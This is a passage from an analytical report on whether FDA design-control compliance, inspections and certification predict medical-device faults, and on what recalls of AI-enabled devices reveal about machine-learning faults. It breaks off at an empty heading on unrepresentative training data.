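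Of the devices that passed, 9.5% have a serious fault, and 90% of the devices with a serious fault passed. Both figures correctly answer the question of how often, though a manufacturer would probably quote the first and a critic the second.

To halve the chance of a serious fault to 5%, the audit would have to stop 55 of the 100 faulty devices instead of 10. Repeating the same audit would not help much. A device that passed ten completely independent audits would still have about a 6% chance of a serious fault, and real audits of one device are far from independent because they all examine the same records.

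None of this shows whether the work behind the records prevented faults. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 devices would have had serious faults without design reviews or tests, and that every firm follows every step, which prevents 200 of those faults. Every device then passes the audit, so the audit cannot distinguish faulty devices from sound ones. All 100 remaining faults coexist with complete paperwork, even though the process prevented two-thirds of the faults. A large number of faulty devices with complete records is therefore not, by itself, evidence that design controls fail. Testing that claim also requires the fault rate among devices with incomplete records.

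The sources below supply parts of such a table, but none of them sorts individual devices in both ways.

### Eleven of the 12 most dangerous recalls

Ronquillo and Zuckerman (2017) searched the FDA's databases for devices recalled from 2011 to 2015 mainly because of software defects. They found 627 devices, with 1.4 million units. Twelve of the devices, with 190,596 units, were in the highest-risk class of recall. Most of the 12 were in anaesthesiology or general hospital care, with one in cardiology and one in neurology. The 12 make up 1.9% of the recalled devices, close to the 1.8% of software recall events that Alemzadeh and colleagues found in that class for 2006 to 2011.

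Eleven of the 12 recalled devices had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and the other was exempt from premarket review. Ronquillo and Zuckerman conclude that premarket regulation has not caught every software problem that could harm patients. The recalls support that conclusion, but they don't show that cleared devices are more dangerous than devices with premarket approval, the stricter route. Most devices that need the FDA's permission get it through 510(k) clearance, so a small sample could easily include no devices with premarket approval. For example, if one software device in 20 had premarket approval, a random selection of 12 would include no such device more than half the time.

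Clearance also doesn't establish that the 11 cleared devices had complete paperwork. The FDA doesn't ordinarily inspect a firm's quality system before clearance, so its reviewers may never see the review minutes, the full test records or the history of changes. The firm may also have changed the software several times since clearance without needing a new submission.

The exempt device could also be in either column. Being exempt from premarket review does not exempt a device from design controls, so its manufacturer probably still had to keep a design file. All 12 recalls belong in the table's serious-fault row, but we can't determine from the recalls alone which column each belongs in.

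The moderate-risk recalls included five electronic medical record systems, with 9,347 units. Ronquillo and Zuckerman expected the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in late 2016, to further weaken the safeguards for software. The Act removed some health software from the legal definition of a device. Faults in that software no longer lead to device recalls, and its makers don't have to keep a design file, so it would no longer appear in the table.

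### How often investigators find gaps in design records

An FDA investigator who sees a possible violation lists it on Form 483 and gives the form to the firm. If the problems are serious enough, the agency may follow up with a warning letter. FDA slides for 2013 and 2016 give the number of observations and citations for each part of the quality system. *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), from the law firm Covington, counts the letters for 2025 that the agency had published. These figures cover all devices, not just software.

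| Year | Inspection observations about design controls | Warning-letter citations about design controls | Quality-system warning letters that mention design controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 506 of 3,534 (14%) | 156 of 938 (17%) | 91 of 144 (63%) |
| 2016 | 382 of 3,027 (13%) | 107 of 594 (18%) | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 26 of 38 (68%) |

The last column covers only firms that the FDA considered bad enough to warn, so it makes incomplete design records look more common than they are. In 2013, the FDA sent warning letters to 4% of the domestic firms it inspected and 16% of the foreign ones. In 2016, it carried out 2,175 inspections and recorded 382 observations about design controls. Even if each observation came from a different inspection, at least 82% of inspections found no problem with design controls. The FDA saw no need for any action in 1,130 of the inspections, just over half.

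That 82% must overstate the share of firms with complete design files, but these data can't show by how much. Some inspections are abbreviated, and even in a full one the investigator reads only some of the files, so a firm with 40 products might have one bad file that nobody opened. The count also leaves out some observations because it comes from the FDA's electronic inspection tools, and investigators prepare some of the forms by hand, as the agency explains in *Inspection Observations*.

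Of the 382 design-control observations in 2016, 106 concerned validation, 69 design changes and 48 verification. Only 28 concerned the design history file itself, and six concerned planning. So "incomplete" mostly meant that investigators objected to how firms tested and changed their products, or to the lack of evidence that they had done so properly. They seldom found that a firm had no plan. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that inspections involve more than checking for signatures. But an objection to a firm's validation doesn't mean that the product has a fault.

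This series will be hard to continue beyond 2025. By early May 2026, the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the quality rule that took effect that February, and risk management was the most frequent problem (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). An FDA compliance officer quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR* pointed out that investigators used to record the same failings under design validation. A rise in risk-management observations in 2026, or a fall in design-control ones, could therefore reflect only a change in how investigators classify them.

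### Do inspections and certificates predict recalls?

If good records go with good products, plants that do well in inspections should have fewer recalls afterwards. Ball, Siemsen and Shah tested this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), using seven years of data from the device industry. The data included the outcomes of 4,767 FDA inspections, along with 2,863 recalls, from 2,244 plants, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). Their statistical model estimates how a plant's recall risk changes over time and allows for repeated recalls.

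Inspection outcomes predicted recalls reliably, but became unreliable predictors as the same investigator returned to the same plant. Whatever the inspection outcome, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

Siemsen suggests that managers and a familiar investigator may become too comfortable with each other, which lets the plant relax its standards. Ball and colleagues estimate that if the FDA never sent the same investigator to a plant twice, there would be about 100 fewer recalls a year, a 20% drop, and travel would cost an extra $800,000. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls. But the FDA may tend to send the same investigator back to plants that already have problems, and those plants would have more recalls no matter who inspected them. An experiment that assigned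 investigators at random could separate the two explanations.

The study is good evidence that inspection results are related to real problems, but it doesn't show that a clean inspection makes a serious fault unlikely. In the invented table, devices that fail the audit are almost twice as likely to have a serious fault as devices that pass. With enough devices, a researcher would correctly report that the audit predicts faults, even though 90% of the faulty devices pass it.

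The study also covers plants rather than individual devices, and it includes recalls of every kind, whether caused by a dirty production line or a miscoded dose calculation. An investigator can see the dirty line, but the coding error may leave no trace in the records, so inspections might predict hardware recalls much better than software recalls.

Another difficulty is that investigators review a plant's recalls, complaints and adverse event reports before they arrive, as an FDA official explains in RAPS's *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*. If a plant has had a recall, the investigator knows where to look for gaps in the records. Plants with past recalls may also be more likely to have future ones. Some of the link between bad inspections and later recalls could therefore come from this history rather than from the records themselves.

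A certificate from a private auditor is another sign that a firm follows its procedures. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) compared FDA inspection results at certified device plants with those at similar, matched plants that were uncertified. The certificates were under ISO 9000, the family of general quality standards that includes ISO 9001. Plants certified early, when the standard was still spreading, complied significantly better than their matches. The advantage was smaller for plants certified later, and compliance got worse in the years after certification.

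One possible reason is that the early plants sought a certificate because they already cared about their procedures, while later ones did so because customers had started to ask for one. Whether or not that is the reason, a certificate's age matters. Gray and colleagues measured only whether plants followed the required process, so their study covers the table's columns but not its rows. If a certificate becomes weaker evidence of good records as it ages, it must also become weaker evidence of a good product, unless it reflects something about the product that the records do not.

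A better study would match each software device that had a serious recall with a similar device of the same age that had none. Reviewers would judge whether each device's design file was complete on the day of release, without knowing which device had been recalled. If 10% of the faulty devices and 5% of the sound ones had inadequate files, as in the invented table, the study would need about 430 devices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Only 12 of the 627 devices that Ronquillo and Zuckerman found were in the highest-risk class of recall, so the study would have to include moderate-risk recalls too. The files are private, but FDA investigators have the right to read them.

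### The Therac-25 and the infusion pumps

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the clearest case of a dangerous device with poor paperwork. It dates from before the FDA's manufacturing rules covered design, and it apparently had neither documented software specifications nor a software test plan. An inspector enforcing today's rule would have had obvious grounds to object to both omissions without finding the fault in the code.

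Infusion pumps are a harder case for process-based assurance because design controls had been mandatory for years when the pumps' problems became a national concern. According to the FDA's white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), from 2005 to 2009 the agency received about 56,000 adverse event reports involving the pumps, including numerous injuries and deaths, and firms carried out 87 pump recalls. Of these recalls, 14 were Class I and 70 were Class II.

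The Class I share for pumps, 16%, is much higher than the 3.5% among all the computer-related recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied. The pump figure includes mechanical and electrical faults, and any fault is more dangerous in a machine that delivers opioids or insulin, so the difference doesn't mean that pump makers were unusually careless.

The number of reports is harder to interpret. US hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million external pumps in 2006, so 56,000 reports in five years would be about one a year for every 180 pumps. That rate is rough because some reports came from pumps in people's homes, which the two million excludes. A report also doesn't establish that the pump was at fault.

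The FDA accepted that user error may have caused some of the events but concluded that many were related to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can also lead users into error. The most common problems were software defects, confusing interfaces, and mechanical or electrical failures. They occurred across manufacturers, types of pump and places of use. Lax record-keeping at one or two firms would not explain problems this widespread. They suggest either that many firms were breaking the rules or that firms could follow the rules and still design pumps with these faults.

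We can't tell from the white paper which it was, because it gives no information about the firms' design files. Some of the pumps in use in 2005 may also have been designed before 1997. The comparison with the Therac-25 is therefore weaker than it seems. One manufacturer apparently lacked basic documents, and an industry required to have them still had 14 recalls of the most serious kind in five years, but we don't know how many of the recalled pumps had complete files.

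The FDA's response shows what the agency thought was missing. The agency admitted that dealing with pump failures case by case "has not been adequate" and that many problems kept recurring. In draft guidance, it advised manufacturers to submit more detail about design and engineering, explain how they had reduced risks at each stage of a pump's life, and validate each pump for the setting where people would use it, such as a hospital or a home. It also said it might, in some circumstances, withhold clearance until it had inspected the factory.

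Some of this was a request for more and better paperwork, including an assurance case for each pump. But manufacturers could also submit their pumps' code before the premarket review, and FDA experts would run static analysis on it to find programming errors. The agency had also worked with outside researchers to develop an openly available safety model and reference specifications that manufacturers could use to check their own software. These measures produce evidence about the product, so they can expose a fault even when every document is in order.

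On a later web page, also called *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA reports that it carried out the planned actions, but this does not show whether pumps became safer. That would require comparing the rate of serious faults before and after 2010, adjusting for the number of pumps in use and for any increase in reporting that the initiative itself caused.

### Case for Quality

In 2011 the FDA studied the wider gap between following the rules and making good devices. It interviewed quality experts and manufacturers, examined its own databases, and published the results that October in *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*.

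*FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (Newberger, 2011) describes interviews in which firms told the agency that they often had to put compliance before quality, because a lapse in compliance was more likely to bring a Form 483 or a warning letter. They also complained that investigators interpreted the rules inconsistently. Some saw a reason not to make their devices safer, because the FDA might then require them to update or recall the units already in use.

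Manufacturers have an obvious interest in telling a regulator that its rules are counterproductive, and interviews can't show how often a firm neglected a product to look after its records. But the incentive manufacturers describe is plausible. An investigator can prove in an afternoon that a signature is missing but might need months to prove that an alarm threshold is badly chosen, so a manager who wants an uneventful inspection will deal with the signature first.

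The statistics in the report are weaker. The FDA found that serious adverse event reports had outpaced the industry's growth by 8% a year since 2001. Newberger, a lawyer at a firm that advises device companies, objects that the agency had not adjusted for the number of devices in use and had been urging firms to report more. Both objections are good, and the FDA acknowledged both points.

The programme that followed, *Case for Quality*, treats compliance as the baseline and encourages firms to adopt practices that go beyond it. The founding review found that manufacturers who focused on the main quality risks often had fewer complaints, fewer investigations and lower quality costs than their competitors. The FDA acknowledges in *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* that enforcement alone does not necessarily make manufacturers focus on improving their products.

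In a 2018 pilot, independent appraisers assessed how mature practices were at volunteer firms' sites, and the FDA used the results to prioritise its inspections of those sites. The pilot became permanent as the *Voluntary Improvement Program*. In ISACA's *FDA Announces Formal Support for Voluntary Improvement Program*, the FDA's manager for Case for Quality describes the final guidance as policy for using the appraisals in the agency's day-to-day work.

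By 2024 more than 100 facilities had enrolled, and the FDA's *2024 CDRH Safety Report* (2024), from its device centre, credits the participating companies with a "year-over-year downward trend in recalls". This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the programme prevents faults:

- The report doesn't compare the participants with similar firms outside the programme.
- Firms that volunteer for an appraisal are probably more interested in quality than others. The programme is also tiny beside the nearly 22,000 device manufacturers that the FDA oversees.
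- Some firms may have joined after an unusually bad year, in which case their recalls would probably have fallen anyway.
- If participants receive fewer inspections, investigators have fewer chances to discover a problem that the firm should have reported. The number of recalls could then fall without any change in the number of faults.

The FDA could deal with most of these problems by letting a random half of the applicants join a year before the others. It would also need a way to count faults that doesn't depend on inspections, such as having outside reviewers read a sample of complaints from both groups.

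### Appraising firms instead of products

The FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot went further. If a firm could show that it was very good at developing software, the agency might be able to review its individual products less closely and monitor how they performed once they were on sale. The pilot began in July 2017 with only nine companies, because federal law requires an agency to get special approval before asking ten or more parties for identical information.

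The FDA appraised the firms' leadership, staff, risk management, change control, testing and several other areas. As a first test, it took submissions it had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documentation with a summary of the firm's appraisal. Later it prepared mock packages for new products that it planned to compare with the ordinary review. Every real product still went through the ordinary review, so patient safety did not depend on the tests.

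*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which presents the FDA's conclusions, reports that appraisers learned more from figures showing how well a firm's processes worked over time than from its written procedures alone. They collected 250 such indicators and measures, in categories including complaints, defects, regression tests and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). The FDA also distinguished levels of maturity. At the first level, a firm could show that it followed its documented procedures. At a higher level, it could point to particular occasions when its own data had led it to improve a process or a device. An audit that looked only at the records would not distinguish between the two firms.

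Reviewers had trouble using appraisal summaries. They could work with a bare statement that the firm had passed, if nobody expected them to look further, or with a detailed report that they could study. Anything in between left them with more questions than answers, especially if they had not seen an appraisal themselves. The first appraisals also had no fixed criteria, because the agency did not want to constrain the design too early, and their results were not specific enough to support decisions about products.

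The FDA's most important finding was that appraising a firm could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It found these reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted further work before deciding which, if any, could rely on an appraisal alone. This makes sense because a firm may have excellent version control, fast bug fixes and honest managers, and still build a product on a false medical assumption. Appraising the firm would not reveal that error, which is about patients rather than how the firm works.

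The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a programme. The FDA decided that the approach was not practical under existing law and that the agency would need new powers from Congress. It could test the approach only on novel devices going through the De Novo classification route, and the nine firms in the pilot had few of those. Any special rules it set for one of these devices would also have applied to later devices from other firms that claimed to be equivalent.

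The FDA listed as one of the Pre-Cert pilot's premises that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes results in safe and effective software, but the pilot did not test whether firms with better appraisals release fewer serious faults. To test that, the agency would have needed many more firms, including some with poor appraisals, and several years of data on the faults in their products. The nine volunteer firms could show how an appraisal might work, but they were too few, and probably too similar, to show how much a good appraisal should lower the estimated chance of a fault.

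## What do recalls of AI-enabled devices show?

About one in twenty of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list has been recalled, and the published reasons seldom concern the machine-learned component. Firms have recalled these products for flipped images, lost data, short battery life and weak reagents, problems that can also occur in devices without machine learning. Researchers have also found more recalls among devices without a reported clinical study, but much of that difference may be because devices with and without such studies tend to be of different kinds.

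### What is on the list

The FDA builds its list of AI-enabled devices by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is incomplete, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The list includes both devices that merely incorporate machine learning and devices that consist of it, so a whole CT scanner can appear beside a small program that only looks for strokes on scans.

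Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024, of which 664 were software alone and 239 combined software with hardware. Firms had recalled 43 of the devices, including 29 with hardware. The recall rate was therefore 12.1% for devices with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. A scanner may be recalled because a motor, lock or patient table fails, and it then counts as a recalled AI-enabled device even if its model works perfectly.

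### Why the totals disagree

Chen and colleagues found 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the recall database and found 182 recall events. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 113 recalls among 691 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how soon recalls came, using the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had sorted.

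| Study | Devices | End of device list | Recall data up to | Devices with a recall | Recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | – | – | 162 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 2024 | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

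The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one recall number covering three listed scanners counts as three events. Chen and colleagues probably counted product records. Ren and colleagues asked only whether a device had ever been recalled. These totals can't meaningfully be added together, because all the studies used the same FDA list and many of the same recalls.

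The dates seem to explain only part of the differences. Lee and colleagues used a list with 259 more devices than Lin and colleagues did, and both teams searched for recalls in the same month. If they agreed about the older devices, 20 of the 259 newer ones (7.7%) must have had a recall within about 16 months of clearance. But Lee and colleagues estimate that only 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year, which would suggest about nine of the newer devices. The gap with the 903 devices is even harder to explain by dates, since 47 more devices and three more months would have to account for 17 more devices with recalls.

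The teams must have matched recalls to devices differently. A scanner may receive a new clearance for each major version, and one recall can affect several versions. The count of recalled devices depends on whether researchers attach that recall to one clearance or to all of them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each clearance as a separate device, which may miss earlier or later decisions about the same product.

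A few products also account for more than half of the recalls. In Lin and colleagues' list, one product, apparently a radiotherapy system, had 27 recalls, and the top five had 61 between them. (The researchers give the total as 113 in one place and 111 in another, and their table adds up to 112.) Percentages calculated from these recalls therefore mostly reflect problems with a handful of products.

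### Do the recalls come unusually early?

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of their 182 recall events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. The comparison is about how early recalls come, not how often firms recall devices, though Reuters reported it as twice the recall rate.

Recalls will always seem to come early in a list of recently authorised devices, because the late ones haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues also used a method that allows for this to estimate the share of devices still free of recalls at each age: 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The first year therefore accounts for 41% of the five-year drop (3.4 of 8.2 percentage points), so the early concentration appears to be real. The comparison with other devices is weaker because it relies on a separate study, whose devices were authorised from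 2008 to 2017 and may have had more time for late recalls to appear.

AI-enabled devices don't seem to have many recalls. In Everhart and Stern's earlier study, 8.1% of devices with software had a Class I or Class II recall within two years, a higher share than Lee and colleagues estimate for AI-enabled devices after three years. This difference doesn't show that machine learning makes devices safer, because most AI-enabled devices have no hardware that could fail and most are in radiology, a specialty that Everhart and Stern did not study.

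### How many recalls concern the learned model?

The FDA's cause codes don't identify recalls caused by a faulty AI model. Chen and colleagues list 42 causes, and none refers to a model or its training data. A recall of a model trained on the wrong patients would probably be coded as "software design", the same code as a recall for a misplaced button.

That code covers 68 of the 162 recalls (42%). Another 37 (23%) were still under investigation by the firm, 13 (8%) had the code "device design", and process design and process control had 11 each. With seven recalls attributed to software changes, the software codes account for 75 recalls, or 46%. (Chen and colleagues print 91 for software design and device design together, but 68 and 13 make 81, which matches the 50% they report.)

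The 46% software share is the same as Kramer and colleagues found for recalls of computerised devices from 2009 to 2011. The two teams classified causes differently, and some of the 37 unfinished investigations will presumably attribute the recall to software. Still, the recorded causes provide no evidence that machine learning has changed the mix of causes.

Chen and colleagues compare the 46% with 39% for recalls of other software-related devices. They assembled that second group partly by searching the recall records, including the field for the cause, for the word "software". The group therefore includes every recall with a software code, so its 39% depends on the search as well as the devices. They also attribute the special difficulty of AI-enabled devices to algorithms that keep learning after release, but their data contain no evidence of this, and manufacturers generally lock their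 models.

In another classification, Lee and colleagues put 109 of their 182 events (60%), covering 935,063 units, under "diagnostic or measurement errors". These were not necessarily wrong answers from a model, since a device can also give a wrong diagnosis because it flipped an image, opened another patient's scan or used a bad reagent.

The stated reasons for the recalls are more useful than the categories. Lin and colleagues give an example of a recall for each of the 40 recalled devices in their study. In the table below, we sort those examples by where the fault apparently lay, based on descriptions of only a few words each.

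| Apparent location of the fault | Devices | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware or test materials | 14 | Low battery life; a probe handle that may crack; a lock that prevents scanning |
| Ordinary software | 21 | Flipped images; another patient's scan on the screen; a device that is slow to start |
| Possibly the learned model | 3 | Low sensitivity that delays diagnosis; incorrect measurements; unintended video frames that distort an estimate |
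| Instructions for use | 1 | Missing precautions |
| Quality records | 1 | Insufficient documentation of quality procedures |

Even the three possible model faults are doubtful. "Incorrect measurements" could come from a mistake in converting units, and the unintended video frames might come from an ordinary program that chooses which frames the model sees. But some of the 21 ordinary software faults could also involve a model that the short description doesn't mention. Lin and colleagues give only one example per device, so most of the 27 recalls of the radiotherapy system are missing from the table. This evidence suggests only that model faults are a small minority.

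Two of the hardware recalls show why it can be hard to separate a model from the rest of the device. In both, lubricating grease could produce dots or lines that looked like fat on head scans. A model that reads such a scan might report a dot as an abnormality. Engineers testing the model on clean images would find no fault, and the recall would correctly list the grease as the cause.

In the recall for insufficient documentation, the stated defect is in the records, and the description mentions no device malfunction. This is the opposite of a case where the device is faulty but its records are complete.

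Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, describe six recalls in more detail. They present all six as software recalls that could lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, but two concern test materials:

- The BioPlex 2200 ANA Screen, a blood test, could give false negatives because some reagent packs had a low signal. The recall covered 8,804 units.
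- Bacterial contamination in the Sight OLO blood count kit could raise the platelet count. The recall covered 7,450 units.
- Some versions of the Dario diabetes app could log one glucose reading twice, which is an ordinary software fault. It affected 126,271 units, far more than the other five recalls combined.
- Version 5.0.0 of the software for the Incisive CT scanner could produce image artefacts or label an image's orientation wrongly. The recall covered 828 scanners.
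- The BodyGuardian heart monitor could send inaccurate data because nobody had validated the link between the phone software and the monitors. Only eight units were involved.
- In the UniCel DxH 600, a blood cell analyser, a disruption in data collection could cause unusual events that the analyser then wrongly excluded. The recall covered 1,408 units.

The last recall is the closest to a model fault, if a learned component decided which events to exclude. A learned step in image processing could also have caused the artefacts on the CT scans, but nothing in the stated reason suggests it did. The BodyGuardian recall clearly involved a failure to do validation that design controls already required.

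Ren and colleagues conclude instead that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. They took adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, coded the type of problem in each, and checked which of the devices also had a US recall. Use problems appeared for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and wrong output for 10. A difference of one device is too small to matter, and a device with a reported use problem may have been recalled for a different problem. In the codes that Chen and colleagues compiled, the FDA attributed only two of 162 recalls to use error.

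### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, might offer a cleaner comparison because it has been sold both without and with machine learning. Its seller, Acclarent, announced the addition of machine learning in 2021, when the system had been on sale for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

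Reports about Acclarent's TruDi system rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both sued. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

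The increase is large enough to deserve an investigation, but it has several possible explanations. Without the number of operations before and after 2021, nobody can tell whether the rate per operation rose. Surgeons may have used the system much more after the announcement, and the first lawsuit may have prompted more reports. An error in an instrument's position could also come from the older part of the product, because a navigation system normally locates an instrument by tracking it. TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and helps calculate a path between two points.

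TruDi has also had a recall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that in September 2023 Acclarent recalled two builds of software version 2.3.1 when used with two models of a curette, a scraping instrument. Because the problem was limited to particular instruments, it probably had more to do with tracking than with recognising anatomy. This recall would be easy to miscount, because the entry lists clearance K192397, which was submitted in 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the machine learning. Researchers who match recalls by clearance number would include it only if the 2019 clearance is on the AI list.

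### Does clinical validation prevent recalls?

One argument drawn from the recall data is that devices without clinical validation have more recalls, so requiring validation would prevent some of them. Lee and colleagues provide the strongest figures for this argument. The odds of a recall, meaning the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without, were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, or grant clearances that lapse unless the firm supplies confirming data.

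Their analysis adjusted for medical specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for whether the device included hardware, the strongest known predictor of a recall. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study, according to their public documents, had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with a study and 7.2% of those whose documents had no information either way.

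Device type could produce part of this gap even if studies had no effect. Suppose 40% of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with 15% of those with one (both shares are invented). Applying the real recall rates of 12.1% with hardware and 2.1% without gives 6.1% for devices without a study and 3.6% for devices with one. Devices without a study would have 1.7 times the recall rate only because more of them included hardware. For device type to explain the whole gap, the shares would have to be about 57% and 5%, which seems too extreme. The published tables don't give the real shares, but anyone with the device-level data could calculate them.

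Company size may also affect recall counts. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. They suggest that investors may push these firms to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large firms sell more units. If each unit in use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a certain fault in a year, a firm with 100 units has a 1% chance of learning about the fault that year, while a firm with 10,000 units has a 63% chance. The larger firm would therefore be more likely to issue a recall, even if both firms' devices had the same fault.

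Company size is also hard to separate from validation. Clinical validation was missing for 40% of the recalled devices from private companies and 77.7% of those from established public companies. Lee and colleagues included both validation and public status in their model, but whether a firm is publicly traded only roughly indicates how many units it has sold.

Time on the market may also contribute to the association. Older devices have had more time to be recalled, and their public summaries tend to contain less evidence. Lin and colleagues found efficacy data for 23.8% of devices cleared before 2021 and 35.8% of those cleared from 2021 on. Lee and colleagues divided devices into those cleared before and after 2020, which treats a device from 2005 and one from 2019 as equally old.

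Ren and colleagues handled time and hardware better. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare recall rates among devices that haven't been recalled yet. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Devices with hardware had a ratio of 4.45 (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices missing information about clinical studies had a ratio of 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower recall rate to one more than three times as high, including no difference.

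Ren and colleagues nevertheless call missing information one of the most significant factors, because they counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability of a ratio above 1 was at least 80%, a looser standard than the usual 95%. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they predicted a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing. These predictions are very uncertain. The interval for the first ran from 1.2% to 12.7%, which easily includes the other two.

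Their method may also understate the effect. It pulls weak associations towards 1 to avoid false positives, since there are over 30 factors and only 43 recalled devices. It also adjusts for manufacturers' safety notices in Europe. If poor validation leads to a fault, and the fault leads to both a European notice and an American recall, adjusting for the notice removes part of validation's effect on recalls. The interval therefore doesn't prove that validation is useless.

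In the figures from Windecker and colleagues, devices with better validation studies were not recalled less often, although one might expect them to be if validation prevented recalls. Only one of the 193 devices with a retrospective study had a recall, compared with three of 41 with a prospective non-randomised study and one of 12 with a randomised trial. This doesn't show that trials cause recalls. Firms may run prospective studies mainly for riskier or more complicated devices, which would have more recalls anyway. The same kind of selection could also explain the result that favours validation.

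There may be too few well-tested devices to show soon whether testing reduces recalls. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices listed by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. At the recall rate Ren and colleagues found, one would expect fewer than two of those 34 to have a recall, so even if testing prevented every recall, the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

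Existing records allow a check on whether validation explains the whole difference in recalls between devices with and without clinical studies. A clinical study of a program that detects lesions can't stop a scanner's lock from jamming, so if devices without studies also have more recalls for locks, batteries and grease, something other than validation is producing at least part of the difference. The check would require little more than reading the stated reasons for the recalls, but with only about 14 hardware or material cases among the 40 examples from Lin and colleagues, it would detect only a large effect.

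## Which machine-learning faults can escape both the required process and the recall system?

A machine-learning fault can pass every required check if the firm's test data have the same flaw as its training data. It can then stay out of the recall database if the device still performs, on average, as the firm claims. Five types of fault can do both: unrepresentative training data, wrong labels, reliance on misleading cues, poor performance in a subgroup, and loss of performance under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training and test data. The types overlap, and one model can have several.

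### Why a missed cancer may break no rule

If a program that looks for cancer on scans has a specified sensitivity of 90%, it will miss about one cancer in ten. Each miss may seriously harm a patient, but the program is performing as specified, and a recall requires a violation of the law. The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a blood test sold as having 95% sensitivity. If the firm finds that sensitivity has dropped to 90% and modifies the tests in the field to restore it, that is a recall, whereas raising sensitivity from 95% to 98% is an enhancement.

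If an infusion pump delivers ten times the dose on its screen even once, it has failed, but one wrong answer from a model is much weaker evidence of a fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong, but no single patient's record would show it.

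There may also be no published sensitivity figure to compare a device's performance with. Lin and colleagues found that the public summaries reported sensitivity for only 166 of 691 AI-enabled devices (24%). The firms' own specifications may contain more. But if a firm has never claimed a particular sensitivity in children, low sensitivity in children doesn't contradict any stated claim. The firm could probably improve it in an update and call the update an enhancement.

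The FDA has other grounds for treating a fix as a recall, though someone has to notice the problem first. A correction generally counts as a recall if it addresses a violation of the quality system rules, and a firm that never validated its model on the patients it is meant for could be in violation whatever accuracy it claims. The agency also regards a rising failure rate, or a new kind of failure, as a possible sign that a device is not performing as represented.

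### Unrepresentative training data

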